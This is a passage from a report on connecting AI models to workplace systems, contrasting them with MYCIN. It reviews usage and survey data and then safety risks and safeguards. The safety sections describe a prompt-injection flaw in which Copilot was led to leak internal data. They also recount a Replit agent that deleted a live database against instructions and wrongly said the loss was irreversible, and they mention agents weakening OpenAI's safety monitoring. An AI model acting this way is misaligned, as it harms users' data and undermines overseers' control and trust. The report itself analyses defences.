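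## Usage data and surveys from companies and other workplaces

If missing connections kept MYCIN from patients, AI models in other workplaces should be most useful where they can reach the information a task needs, and least useful where someone has to gather it by hand. Few companies have tested this in controlled trials, so most of the evidence comes from usage logs and surveys. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from hospitals but covers many more kinds of work.

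### From a customer's question to a database

A language model can draw only on its training and on the text it is currently processing. Companies mainly use document search and tool calls to get their own information into that text.

Document search works well for manuals, policies and old emails. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning or wording and gives them to the model with the question.

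Tool calls let a model get data from a database or change something in it. The company gives the model a list of tools, such as one that fetches invoices, and describes what each does and what input it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text.

A connector is software that links a model to another system. Companies used to need a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a system, so 5 applications and 20 systems could require 100 connectors. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard intended to reduce this work. Each system gets one MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and data. Any application that follows the standard can use that server, so a company with 20 systems would need 20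 servers.

Suppose a customer of a phone company asks why this month's bill is £42 when it is usually £30. A connected model might handle the query like this:

1. The customer has logged in, so the company's software already has the account number. It sends the model the question, some standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model has no record of the bill, so it requests the last two invoices for the account.
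3. The software checks the permissions, which allow it to read this customer's invoices and nobody else's. It then queries the billing database.
4. Both invoices include a £40 plan. The earlier one also has a £10 discount, and the later one has a £2 charge for a call abroad.
5. The model searches the company's documents for its rules on discounts and gets a passage explaining that new customers' discounts end after a year.
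6. It writes a reply that accounts for the £12 difference. If the customer disputes the £2 charge, the model can request a refund. The company may have set the software to grant small refunds automatically and send larger ones to an employee.

Steps 2 to 5 resemble MYCIN's backward chaining, but the doctor had to type in any facts MYCIN was missing. This model gets them from the company's systems, so the customer types one sentence instead of 50 answers. MYCIN's rules also determined which questions appeared, whereas a language model selects its tools case by case and sometimes answers without looking up a fact it needs.

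Permissions matter because the model may make a mistake, or may wrongly treat something in the customer's message as an instruction.

The connection helps only with facts that someone has recorded. If a salesperson promised over the phone that the discount would last two years and didn't write it down, the model's answer will match every company document and still be wrong.

### Access to information in the Economic Index

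Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people and companies use its Claude models. The September 2025 edition has a chapter on companies that build Claude into other software through its API. Anthropic used software to sort a million prompts and responses from August 2025 by task. In 77% of them, companies delegated the task to Claude, and in 12% someone worked on it with Claude. In Anthropic's ordinary chat application, the split was nearly even.

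Anthropic then compared how much text companies sent for each type of task, including any files and data, with how much Claude wrote in response. Tasks with 1% more input had 0.38% more output on average. At that rate, a task with twice as much input has only about 30% more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30).

Anthropic infers from this that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's abilities do. Longer outputs tend to come from more complex tasks, and companies pay for all the text they send, so they have reason to send only what the task needs. Complex tasks therefore seem to need disproportionately more information, and a company whose information is scattered or unwritten will struggle to supply it. Anthropic contrasts rewriting part of a program, where all the code is in one place, with planning how to sell to an important client, where only the sales staff know some of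 what is needed.

The inference is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The logs contain only the requests that companies sent, so they do not record projects that companies abandoned, whether because they could not assemble the data or because Claude's answers were poor. Output length is also a rough measure of complexity, since a one-word decision on an insurance claim can depend on hundreds of pages. Anthropic acknowledges that some models perform worse on very long inputs, which could contribute to the same pattern. Because Anthropic sells models, it also has some reason to prefer an explanation that attributes the problem to its customers' records.

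Price seems to have mattered less. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use.

The next edition, from January 2026, supports a rival explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded less often as the work became more complex. The model may not have been good enough, or users may not have given it the facts it needed. The logs cannot settle which, because they do not record what facts were missing from a failed task. The data were from November 2025, so the success rates themselves are out of date.

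In that edition Anthropic also found that use remained concentrated in a small number of tasks, mostly related to coding. This fits the idea that models do best where the information is in one place and easy to reach. But code has other advantages, since a programmer can run it to see whether it works, and models are particularly good at writing it.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to separating the model from its connections. It compares ordinary chats with Claude Code, a tool that works directly on the files in a user's project, and rates from 1 to 5 how much of the decision-making people left to Claude. With the same model, Sonnet, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The way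 people reach a model therefore seems to affect how they use it. However, people who want to hand over a whole task may choose Claude Code for that reason, and leaving more to a model does not necessarily mean getting better work from it.

The June edition also includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. When asked which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, and why, they most often said it lacked the judgement, awareness of context and situational reasoning required. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. A lack of "awareness of context" could mean that the model had no access to information such as the minutes of last week's meeting, or that it had the minutes but was unable to recognise their significance.

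The respondents were also far from typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Only 12% were women, and Anthropic had excluded people who rarely used Claude.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software development is a good place to see what happens once integration is no longer the main problem, because coding tools can read a company's code directly and work inside the programs developers already use.

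*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target of doubling each engineer's pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

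The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and rose to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as they used them more. The rest of the doubling came from an increase across all developers at once in early 2026. Some of that increase may also be due to AI, for example to automated reviewing.

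The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects. But developers do not seem to have inflated the count to meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request nearly doubled in length.

Reviewing did not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

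| Share of pull requests with … | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so reviewers had far more to review and had not become lazy.

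The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. But both measures cover only a short period. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

AI helped much less with older code. In projects created since 2022, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The tools could presumably read both kinds of code, so access to files does not obviously explain the difference. Older code may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, like the salesperson's promise. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the study cannot separate the effect of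 technology from that of age.

### From writing code to releasing software

Another study looked at many more developers and followed their work further towards the user. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, summarises the research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who used data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They distinguished three kinds of AI tool and measured the cumulative effect on coding activity:

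| Tools | Increase in coding activity |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| The above plus agents that write code alongside the developer | 140% |
| The above plus agents that work on a task unattended | 180% |

The number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to steps that people still did much as before, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because they did not estimate an effect on releases for unattended agents, which cannot release software themselves. The gap between 140% and 30% is probably a better comparison, and it is still large.

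Even the additional releases may not have been worth much. More new apps have been appearing in four popular app stores since early 2025, but downloads and user reviews have not risen to match. Many of these apps seem to have few or no users. Because they have already been released, checking can't be the obstacle, and there may be no demand for some of them.

The company in He and colleagues' study avoided part of this bottleneck by using software to review other software. As a result, changes weren't held up, but fewer people knew what was in the code.

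Scientific research could run into a similar bottleneck. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones will pile up. A longer list is not necessarily bad, since scientists can pick the best hypotheses from it, but giving a model access to more of the laboratory's files will not make a cell culture grow faster.

### Anthropic's staff and customers

Anthropic uses an unusually large number of agents internally. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would take non-technical staff half the working week. Some employees now build tools to keep track of their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*,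 reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions there happen because an agent is waiting for a person.

This company's situation is almost the opposite of MYCIN's, because its staff know the models well and it has organised much of its work around them. Its experience may show what other companies can expect later, but a firm that has not yet connected a model to its invoices is unlikely to have more agents waiting for attention than its staff can handle.

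For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 American businesses that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary, reports that they described almost 300 uses. It adds that tools which fitted into existing routines mostly brought almost no benefit, and that the bottleneck was the people who had to check the output.

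Although this seems to contradict the advice MYCIN's developers drew from their 1980 survey of doctors, to disturb existing routines as little as possible, the two findings concern different outcomes. The Stanford group wanted to know what would make doctors willing to use a program at all, while Anthropic's interviewees already used one and were describing where it had been useful. A tool that fits easily into a routine may gain users quickly and still save little, because everything around it stays the same. There are exceptions, such as INSPIRE's prompts, which substantially changed prescribing from within an ordinary order form.

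Reorganising work creates conflicts that connecting AI to a company's software cannot resolve. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that some of the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed built automation that worked, then shelved it because of staff resistance, an uneven division of work or a lack of supporting measures. A law firm went back to its old process after employees objected.

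Staff sometimes had good reasons to resist. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (发现明日产品的, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that some heavy users passed long AI-written documents to colleagues, who had to work out what the documents meant. The sender might have spent seconds on a message that took the reader more than ten minutes. Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so that they could spend the time walking their dogs.

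In the same account, a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience used Claude to build software that monitors filtration rates. As more employees do this, it becomes unclear who will maintain the software, a problem that MYCIN's group would have recognised. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard in the same way, but gave up the idea after working out what it would involve.

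### How many businesses use AI, and why others do not

Official figures for business use of AI are much lower than those in the headlines. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to figures quoted in Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, the share was about a quarter, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

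Commercial surveys give far higher numbers. In one survey, described in Axios' *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (2026), about 90% of respondents said they had adopted general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* states that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage work.

Some of the difference comes from the later dates, but much of it comes from who was asked and how. The Census Bureau counts a small restaurant and a bank as one business each, and its question could exclude a firm that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements. Employees may also use AI without their firm reporting it. Anthropic notes that about 40% of employees and consumers said they used AI in 2024, when fewer than one business in ten did.

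The best official evidence on why firms don't use AI is older. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) analysed Census Bureau survey answers from September 2023 to February 2024. The most common reason firms gave was that AI did not apply to their business. A firm that sees no use for a model has no reason to connect it to anything, so lack of need comes before poor connections as an obstacle to adoption.

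These answers should be read with some caution because firms, like the doctors at Stanford, may not recognise a need they have. A builder who had only seen a chatbot write poems in 2023 might well have called AI irrelevant, but might answer differently after seeing an agent prepare quotations from the firm's price list. The survey can't show how many firms would change their minds.

Missing connections are more prominent in surveys of people who already use AI. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76% of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or the context of their work. Salesforce sells software that provides this access, so it had a commercial reason to ask about it. One of its executives claims that AI disconnected from company systems "never earns sustained use". OpenEvidence is a clear counterexample,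 since most of its users kept coming back while it was still a separate app.

The survey reported by Axios, which involves a less obvious commercial interest, supports the same conclusion. Anna Jacobson, who wrote it, told Axios that companies were integrating AI into existing workflows more slowly than they were adopting chatbots. But slow integration does not show how much a company would gain by finishing it.

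### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on disappointing AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The newsletter Konvoy gives the usual version, that 95% of organisations get no return on their investment in AI. Other writers present the figure as the share of AI pilots that fail. If either version were right, it would be strong evidence of a serious obstacle, but it would not show what the obstacle was.

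NANDA's researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. The researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had considered a tool built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in use with a marked effect on productivity or profit.

Out of 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot and 5 of those succeeded, a success rate of 25%. The headline figure of 95% is not the failure rate of pilots, because it includes the 80 organisations that never ran one. It also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which did better, with about 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them.

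The estimate is also imprecise. If it rests on the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. With three successes in a random sample of 52, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 16%, and this sample was not random. The researchers judged success by what interviewees remarked on, not by company accounts, so an organisation that had not measured its return could be counted among those with none. They also looked for results about six months after a pilot, whereas the software company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its target.

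NANDA blames the failures mainly on tools that do not learn from feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, which is close to the integration explanation. The project develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. Its interviews may still contain useful accounts of why particular projects stalled, but the 95% figure adds very little. Konvoy's newsletter lists that figure beside a Morgan Stanley estimate that nearly 25% of companies see measurable benefits from AI. The estimate happens to match the success rate of NANDA's pilots but measures something different.

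### Which obstacle people report most

The obstacles that respondents report depend on how far they have adopted AI. Businesses that do not use it mostly say they have no need for it. Workers who have a chatbot complain that it lacks their company's information. Software teams and Anthropic, where models are already well connected, are short of people to check the output. Complaints about the model's judgement are most prominent among frequent users, who have had the most opportunity to see it fail.

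If all businesses count equally, lack of need is probably the main obstacle, because the large majority still did not use AI in the latest of these official figures. Among organisations that use AI seriously, the best-measured obstacle is checking. Integration comes up often, but the strongest claims for its importance come from companies that sell models or connections to them. No survey here asked the same people to choose among all four obstacles.

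The order also suggests that solving one problem exposes the next. A company that connects a model to its records will get more output from it, which somebody then has to check. This would explain why early users blame access and later ones blame checking, but it is only a guess from comparing different groups. To confirm it, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years.

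A more basic limitation of usage logs is that they don't show whether a model lacked a fact or had it and misused it. A company could investigate this with fairly little work by taking 100 requests that its model had handled badly, having an employee add the missing documents by hand, and running them again. If the model then got 70 right, better connections to those documents would be worth paying for, but if it got only 10 right, they would save time and leave most of the mistakes uncorrected.

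Almost none of this evidence concerns safe deployment. The logs record what people asked, the surveys record what they thought of the result, and the software studies count changes and releases. In one of the software studies, He and colleagues did at least check how often developers reversed a change. None of the surveys or logs measured the equivalent for the phone company's customers, which would be how many received a wrong explanation of their bill and how many of those errors anyone noticed.

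## Safety when a model is connected to an organisation's systems

MYCIN could do very little harm by itself. It could not read or change a patient's record, or order a drug. It only displayed advice on a terminal, and a doctor would have had to check that advice against the patient's condition and write the prescription. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that doctors would have had to take responsibility for acting on the advice. Because each consultation took so long, a faulty rule could have affected only a few patients a day.

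MYCIN wasn't connected to other hospital systems, which made it inconvenient to use but also kept its mistakes from spreading to them. An organisation that connects a model to its records removes both the inconvenience and this protection, so it needs other safeguards. But a separate program isn't necessarily safe either, because people have to enter information by hand and can make mistakes.

### Mistakes in what people type

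MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which its developers added to stop the program from looking stupid. But it did not check a patient's sex against the source of a culture, so when McCarthy entered amniotic fluid from a man as a prank, MYCIN accepted it. According to a footnote in *Major Lessons from This Work*, people without medical training, including one of the authors, caused similar absurdities out of ignorance.

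The developers hoped that overlapping evidence would compensate for most errors. A high fever and a high white cell count both suggest a severe infection, so if someone mistypes one, the other still indicates the severity. This doesn't help when a fact has only one source. If a user wrongly entered that the patient had no allergies, nothing else in the consultation was likely to reveal the mistake.

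Chatbots are more likely than MYCIN was to miss facts that users leave out, because they don't work through a set of required questions. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, users left out necessary facts at the start of more than half of the conversations that the researchers read closely.

### Confidential data in unapproved chatbots

MYCIN's users typed patients' details into a computer at Stanford. An employee who pastes a customer's details into a public chatbot sends them to another company, which may store them or use them to improve its service. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in September 2026. It uses the term "shadow AI" for AI that is not part of an organisation's approved systems and processes.

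Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Heaton (2026) discusses the NCSC's figure of 71% in *Your policy is why they went around you*. That figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 UK employees for Microsoft, according to Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey of over 1,000 American employees by the news site Cybernews. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes the computer maker Lenovo's survey of 6,000 people at large employers in twelve countries. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach report.

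| Origin of the figure | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UK | 71% | Employees who have used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work |
| Microsoft, UK | 51% | Employees who use one every week |
| Cybernews, US | 59% | Employees who use AI tools their company has not formally approved |
| Lenovo, twelve countries | Up to a third | Employees who use AI without oversight from the IT department |
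| Verizon | 67% | AI users on company devices who use a non-company account |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the questions. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 counts towards the 71% but not the 51%. Using a personal account is also different from using an unapproved tool. In a survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog (2026), 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved. The employer's contract with the vendor probably doesn't cover those versions.

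Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". This figure is often misleadingly presented as the share who use unapproved tools, including in Nasstar's headline and by the security company LayerX.

These figures count people who use the tools, and many of them may never paste in anything confidential. Verizon also examined 858,440 transfers to AI tools that were flagged by data-loss software, which watches for sensitive material leaving a company. The most common material was source code. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI risks rise* describes a survey in which 33% of employees said they had put research or data sets into unapproved tools, 27% details about colleagues, such as pay or performance, and 23% financial or sales information. Both methods probably miss a lot. Employees may not admit to sharing such material, and Akamai, which sells security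 services, notes that copying and pasting gets round software designed to monitor files.

Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. Most of this rise could be due to more people using AI, rather than to employees becoming more careless. LayerX reports that Verizon's measure of regular AI use rose from 15% to 45% of employees in a year. If use tripled while attempts nearly doubled, the average user made about a third fewer attempts. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources.

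Heaton argues that employees go around the rules because they need to get their work done and nobody has given them a better tool. The Cybernews survey is consistent with this, but it also found that 93% of executives and senior managers use unapproved AI. In the survey TechIntelPro describes, 69% of the most senior respondents agreed that speed outweighs privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. A ban is unlikely to work if the managers who should enforce it are among those breaking it.

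Approved tools can also expose sensitive data. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, reports a later survey by BlackFog, which sells software to prevent such leaks. In it, 47% of security leaders said an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation, and 77% of the incidents involved an approved tool. The 77% does not by itself show that approved tools are riskier. If 90% of AI use went through approved tools, the other 10% would account for 23% of incidents, making unapproved use about 2.7 times as risky. Security staff also see more of what happens in tools they manage, so the survey may undercount incidents in unapproved ones.

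A secure chat site like Stanford's SecureGPT can keep confidential data under the organisation's control, but users still have to choose what to copy into it and may leave something out. Connecting the model to the patient record addresses both problems but creates several new ones.

### Instructions hidden in data

The phone company's model in the previous section read a customer's message, looked up invoices and could request a refund. MYCIN also took text from users, but it checked each answer against the expected kinds of answer. A false answer could lead to bad advice but could not give MYCIN a new task.

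A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats part of the data as an instruction. The text may be in a customer's email, a web page or a shared document, so the person who wrote it does not need an account on the company's systems. Developers can train models to resist such text and filter some of it out, but neither method is completely reliable.

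How much harm a connected model can do depends on what it can access. An outsider can make a model leak a secret only if the model reads text from the outsider, has access to confidential information and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, but an assistant that reads its user's email, searches the company's files and sends replies needs all three.

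In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and pass internal information to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

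### Permissions wider than the task

Organisations often find it easiest to let a model use the account of the person it is helping. The model can then read everything that person can, including folders someone shared with the whole company by mistake years ago. The mistake may have gone unnoticed because finding those folders by hand would have taken hours, but a model that searches every file can find them in seconds.

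A rule that restricts the model may also fail. Microsoft lets companies label emails as confidential and stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, a coding error caused Copilot to summarise labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they were not already entitled to see. The customers had set the rule correctly and no attacker was involved, but they depended on Microsoft's software to enforce the rule, and most could not easily have checked that it did.

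### Destructive actions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then replied that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

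Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop making changes, but only in the conversation, and the agent's account still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation is a better safeguard than a more forceful instruction because it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

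ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, agents in two recent cases had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Errors repeated at scale

An ordinary mistake can also do more damage when a model makes it. Suppose a phone company introduces a new discount rule and twenty clerks apply it, each with a 5% chance of getting it wrong. On average, one clerk will misapply the rule, and about 5% of customers will get the wrong bill. If a single model replaces the clerks and has the same 5% chance of error, there is a 95% chance that every bill is right and a 5% chance that every bill is wrong.

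The average number of wrong bills is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Errors may also be harder to spot, because the model's wrong bills are all consistent with each other and there is no difference between clerks' bills for a colleague to ask about. Once somebody finds the error, the company can correct it in one place and work out which customers it affected more easily than it could with clerks, provided it has kept a record of what the model did.

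### Treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a general approach to these hazards in October 2026. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, starts from the observation that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code. Nobody can do this with a frontier model, yet companies give such models access to their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. (MYCIN was traditional in this respect, since a user could type HOW and see which rules had led to a conclusion.)

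Nadella wants companies to treat a model as they would treat a powerful employee. A capable person or model with access to important systems can do damage without being malicious, by making mistakes or coming under someone else's control. Companies have for decades limited the damage employees can do by giving each person an identity, restricting what that person can do and logging the activity.

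Most of the essay follows from the principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Nadella traces this principle to information security in the 1970s. The controls therefore have to be outside the model. Logs should be tamper-proof and readable by people, so nobody has to rely on the model's own account of what it did. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Companies should also test how the whole system behaves under failure and attack, and tell those affected when something goes wrong.

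The Replit case supports this well. The agent's account of the damage was wrong, and the safeguard against that damage was an instruction the agent did not follow. The Copilot labelling error fits less well because the control itself failed.

Nadella also recommends that no model be the only check on its own work. This helps little if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, and a second model catches 80% of those errors. One error remains. If the second model has similar weaknesses and catches only 20%, four remain, even though the company is paying for two models. Nadella acknowledges part of this problem, warning that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

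A model should probably have stricter controls than an employee in the same job. An employee who steals data risks losing the job and going to prison, which deters many people even without technical controls. A model has no comparable stake. It may also be easier to trick, since most employees would be suspicious if a stranger emailed them an instruction to forward the payroll, although criminals do fool some of them. Finally, all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, whereas a company's employees differ.

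Microsoft sells both AI models and the tools for controlling them, so Nadella's proposal suits its business. But he also asks customers not to take a provider's assurances on trust, which would include Microsoft's. He repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026) develops it in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, with the example of an analyst who does not get signing rights on a bank's treasury account just for being brilliant. An audited register records who may approve what, and Neely writes that most AI deployments have none.

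### Official guidance on agents

Governments are more cautious than Nadella. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers five areas of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Accountability becomes harder when an agent creates other agents to do parts of a task, because a person has to work out which agent caused an error.

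According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), the Five Eyes agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly. A passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* tells them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

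A hospital that followed this advice strictly could hardly use agents with patients' records, since nearly everything in them is sensitive. It could still use a model to answer a doctor's questions about a record, as long as the model took no action. Nadella, by contrast, accepts that companies will use agents for critical work and asks how to contain them.

The NCSC published interim guidance in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised or intended. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the advice as sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment), oversight and tight access controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that organisations should first decide whether the agent needs only to make suggestions, to act once a person has approved each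 step, or to act alone. The more freely it acts, the stronger the controls should be. Like Nadella, the NCSC advises against relying on safety features built into the model.

### What the safeguards cost

The usual safeguards all make a model slower, less useful or more expensive to run:

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access at first | The model looks things up, and staff make every change | Staff still do much of the work |
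| Least privilege | Each agent has only the data and tools its task requires | Someone has to define the task in advance, and the agent may miss useful facts |
| Human approval | A person confirms payments, deletions and other consequential actions | The agent waits, and the reviewer has less time for other work |
| Logs | Staff can find out what the agent read and did | The logs hold confidential data, and someone has to examine them |
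| Rollback | Staff can restore the earlier state | The organisation has to keep and test backups that the agent cannot reach |
| A way to stop the agent | Staff can interrupt an error before it spreads | Tasks may stop half-finished, and people must be able to take over |

Read-only access is a sensible first stage, and a hospital can be more careful still by first running the model without showing anyone its output. But a model with read-only access can still reveal information, and the Copilot flaw of 2025 involved no change to any file.

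Least privilege works best when the task is predictable. The phone company can restrict its model to one customer's invoices because an answer about a bill never requires another customer's. In medicine, it is harder to predict which records will be needed. At Stanford, ChatEHR helped a pathologist by finding an old diagnosis in another hospital's records. Limiting its access to recent local results would have seemed reasonable, but ChatEHR would then have missed the diagnosis. A possible compromise is to let the model read one patient's whole record and no other patient's, though someone still has to build and test that restriction.

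Many organisations lack adequate logs. In the survey Coker reports, 62% of security leaders could identify which users or departments were sending data to AI tools, but only 48% could produce any record of the types of data sent. After an incident, the other 52% would struggle to tell customers what had leaked.

Rollback saved Lemkin's data, but it works only on things the organisation controls, such as deleted records in its own database. It cannot recall an email that the recipient has read or undo a dose of gentamicin. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand, while checking afterwards may be enough for reversible ones.

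An organisation should also test stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose the phone company halts its model after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment. When the model restarts, it may pay the refund again. The company can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. If this safeguard is missing, the company should find out in a test rather than during a real shutdown. The company also needs staff who can still answer billing questions when the model is stopped, and they are less likely to know how the longer the model has done it for them.

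### When there is more to approve than time to approve it

A doctor using MYCIN would have considered one recommendation after a long consultation, and would usually have examined the patient beforehand. Approval is a more meaningful check under those conditions than when an agent produces proposals faster than people can read them, as happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

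An invented example gives an idea of the problem. An agent proposes 600 refunds a day, of which 1% are wrong. One employee has six hours a day to review them, and a proper check takes three minutes, so the employee can check 120 properly. Assume a proper check catches 70% of errors and a quick glance catches 20%:

| Method | Errors caught per day (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Glance at all 600, at 36 seconds each | 1.2 |
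| Check a random 120 properly | 0.8 |
| Check the 120 riskiest properly, if they contain 4 of the errors | 2.8 |
| Employ five reviewers and check all 600 properly | 4.2 |

Sorting by risk is the best use of a single reviewer, but only if the company knows which proposals are risky. If the model does the sorting, its blind spots will affect both the refunds it proposes and the choice of which ones to check. Checking a random sample catches fewer errors but gives the company an unbiased estimate of how many there are. It may be worth splitting the reviewer's time between the two methods.

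The 20% figure for a quick glance may be too high. A reviewer who sees 99 correct refunds for every wrong one could develop something like doctors' alert fatigue and click "approve" out of habit. The reviewer would still be formally responsible for each refund but would have had little chance of noticing the wrong ones.

Fixed limits don't depend on anyone's attention. The payment system can reject any automatic refund above £20, or stop paying once the day's total reaches £500. These limits will block some legitimate refunds, and they won't catch a wrong refund of £15. But they cap the company's loss however many refunds the agent proposes, and they leave the reviewer with fewer, larger decisions, for which human approval can still work. Human approval can't be the main safeguard for everything an agent does unless the organisation slows the agent to the reviewers' pace or hires many more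 reviewers.

### Is safe integration the harder problem?

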